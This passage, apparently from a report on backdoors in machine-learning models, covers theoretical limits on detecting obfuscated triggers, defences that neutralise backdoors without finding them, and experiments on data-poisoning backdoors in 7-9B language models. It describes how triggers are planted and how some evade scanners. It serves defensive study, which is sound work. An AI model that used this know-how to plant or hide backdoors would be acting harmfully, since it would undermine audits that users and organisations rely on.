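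If secure obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, there is no efficient defence for a class as broad as all circuits of moderate size. An attacker can then hide the special treatment of the trigger inside an obfuscated program. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original secret used to build this program could easily spot the trigger, so records of how a model was made may help where inspecting the finished model fails.

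The assumption that the trigger is random favours the defender, since a real attacker chooses the trigger. If the attacker could choose it in this game, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same, and no defence would be possible.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues argue that defenders should put more effort into methods that neutralise backdoors without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

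Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input, can neutralise a backdoor when the trigger is only a slight change to the input. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, or make the classifier give wrong outputs for every input near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead run the model on inputs that the attacker couldn't predict.

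The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 after wrapping round. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99% of the time. This works even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

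A backdoored model can be wrong on inputs the attacker cares about and still be accurate on average. If the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, a defender can work out the correct answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for two kinds of problem.

In the first case, the answer is nearly a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one with no holes or dents). For linear functions, the defender picks two random points in line with the suspicious input, draws a line through the model's answers at those points and extends it to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The errors grow with the number of input features, though the number of queries doesn't. In the basic version, a model with 100 features must be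 accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee a corrected answer accurate to within 1.

The second kind has yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, and labels close to a Fourier-heavy function, which is a weighted sum of parities with no very small weights. The value of a parity depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Examples of Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the model to find the parities with large weights, which an attacker cannot hide while keeping the model accurate enough. The defender then estimates those weights from fresh, correctly labelled data and builds a new model from them. For some of these functions, this is faster than any known way of learning them from random examples.

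Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they would work on a rented model. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a random sample and has to take only the assumption about the data on trust. That assumption is demanding, and the proofs don't cover photographs or ordinary text. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might work in real systems.

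### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule

Many attackers can only add poisoned examples and can't tamper with the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concludes that such an attacker can't plant a rule that is easy to use with a secret key but infeasible for anyone else to reconstruct, provided that the rule enters training only through the labels.

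Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample of inputs with this rule and trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned *V* from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample *S* can run the same procedure and use

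*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

where *B* is 1 if the newly trained model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 4% of other inputs, *h* has the same error rates. When half the inputs are triggers, it is wrong 7% of the time.

An efficient poisoning attack can therefore plant only a rule that an efficient program can learn, and the defender can reconstruct any such rule with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key makes no difference, because the defender can read a key that is part of the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

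Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each first multiplied by a secret multiplier, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker had 10,000 triggers to train on, and the defender had a labelled sample of the same size. The table gives the average accuracy on triggers and other inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

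| Model | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few to make the rule cryptographically hard, so this part of the experiment shows only that ordinary training failed to learn it.

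Kaneko also tested three published attacks. Average accuracy was 86% for the attacker and 84% for the defender when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but their rules were about as easy to reconstruct as to plant.

### What the proofs mean for a suspect model

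Kaneko's defender starts with far more information than most investigators have. If the attacker used thousands of labelled triggers, the defender may need thousands too, whereas the Patcher repair method starts from one reported failure. The reconstructed rule is also another trained model, not a description that people can read. It could screen incoming text, but a defender who recognises the harmful output could also run the suspect model in isolation and check whether it produces that output.

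In another experiment, the defender had the backdoored model and knew its harmful output but had no labelled triggers. The defender used a trigger-inversion program, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers, then labelled each one by the model's response. The backdoor fired only when several secret strings all appeared in the input. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. The main obstacle for a complicated trigger was therefore collecting enough examples.

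The theorem also doesn't cover several real attacks, including those in which a supplier edits the weights or an attacker optimises the poisoned inputs themselves. Some attacks on image classifiers do the latter by subtly altering correctly labelled pictures. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness by optimising the inputs, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

The impossibility results concern models built to make a proof possible, where the trainer always controls the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. They don't show that common backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who only posts poisoned comments on the web controls none of these, and practical scanners find many backdoors planted through data. Even so, Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that a scanner will find every one, because it concerns reconstructing a rule from known triggers,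 not detecting that a backdoor exists.

A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence about weights from an untrusted firm than about a classifier that the bank trained itself on outside data. The bank could prevent tampering with the random numbers by supplying them itself and demanding a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training alone. The proof is also much harder to arrange when the bank is paying for the firm's expertise, because the firm then decides how to train the model.
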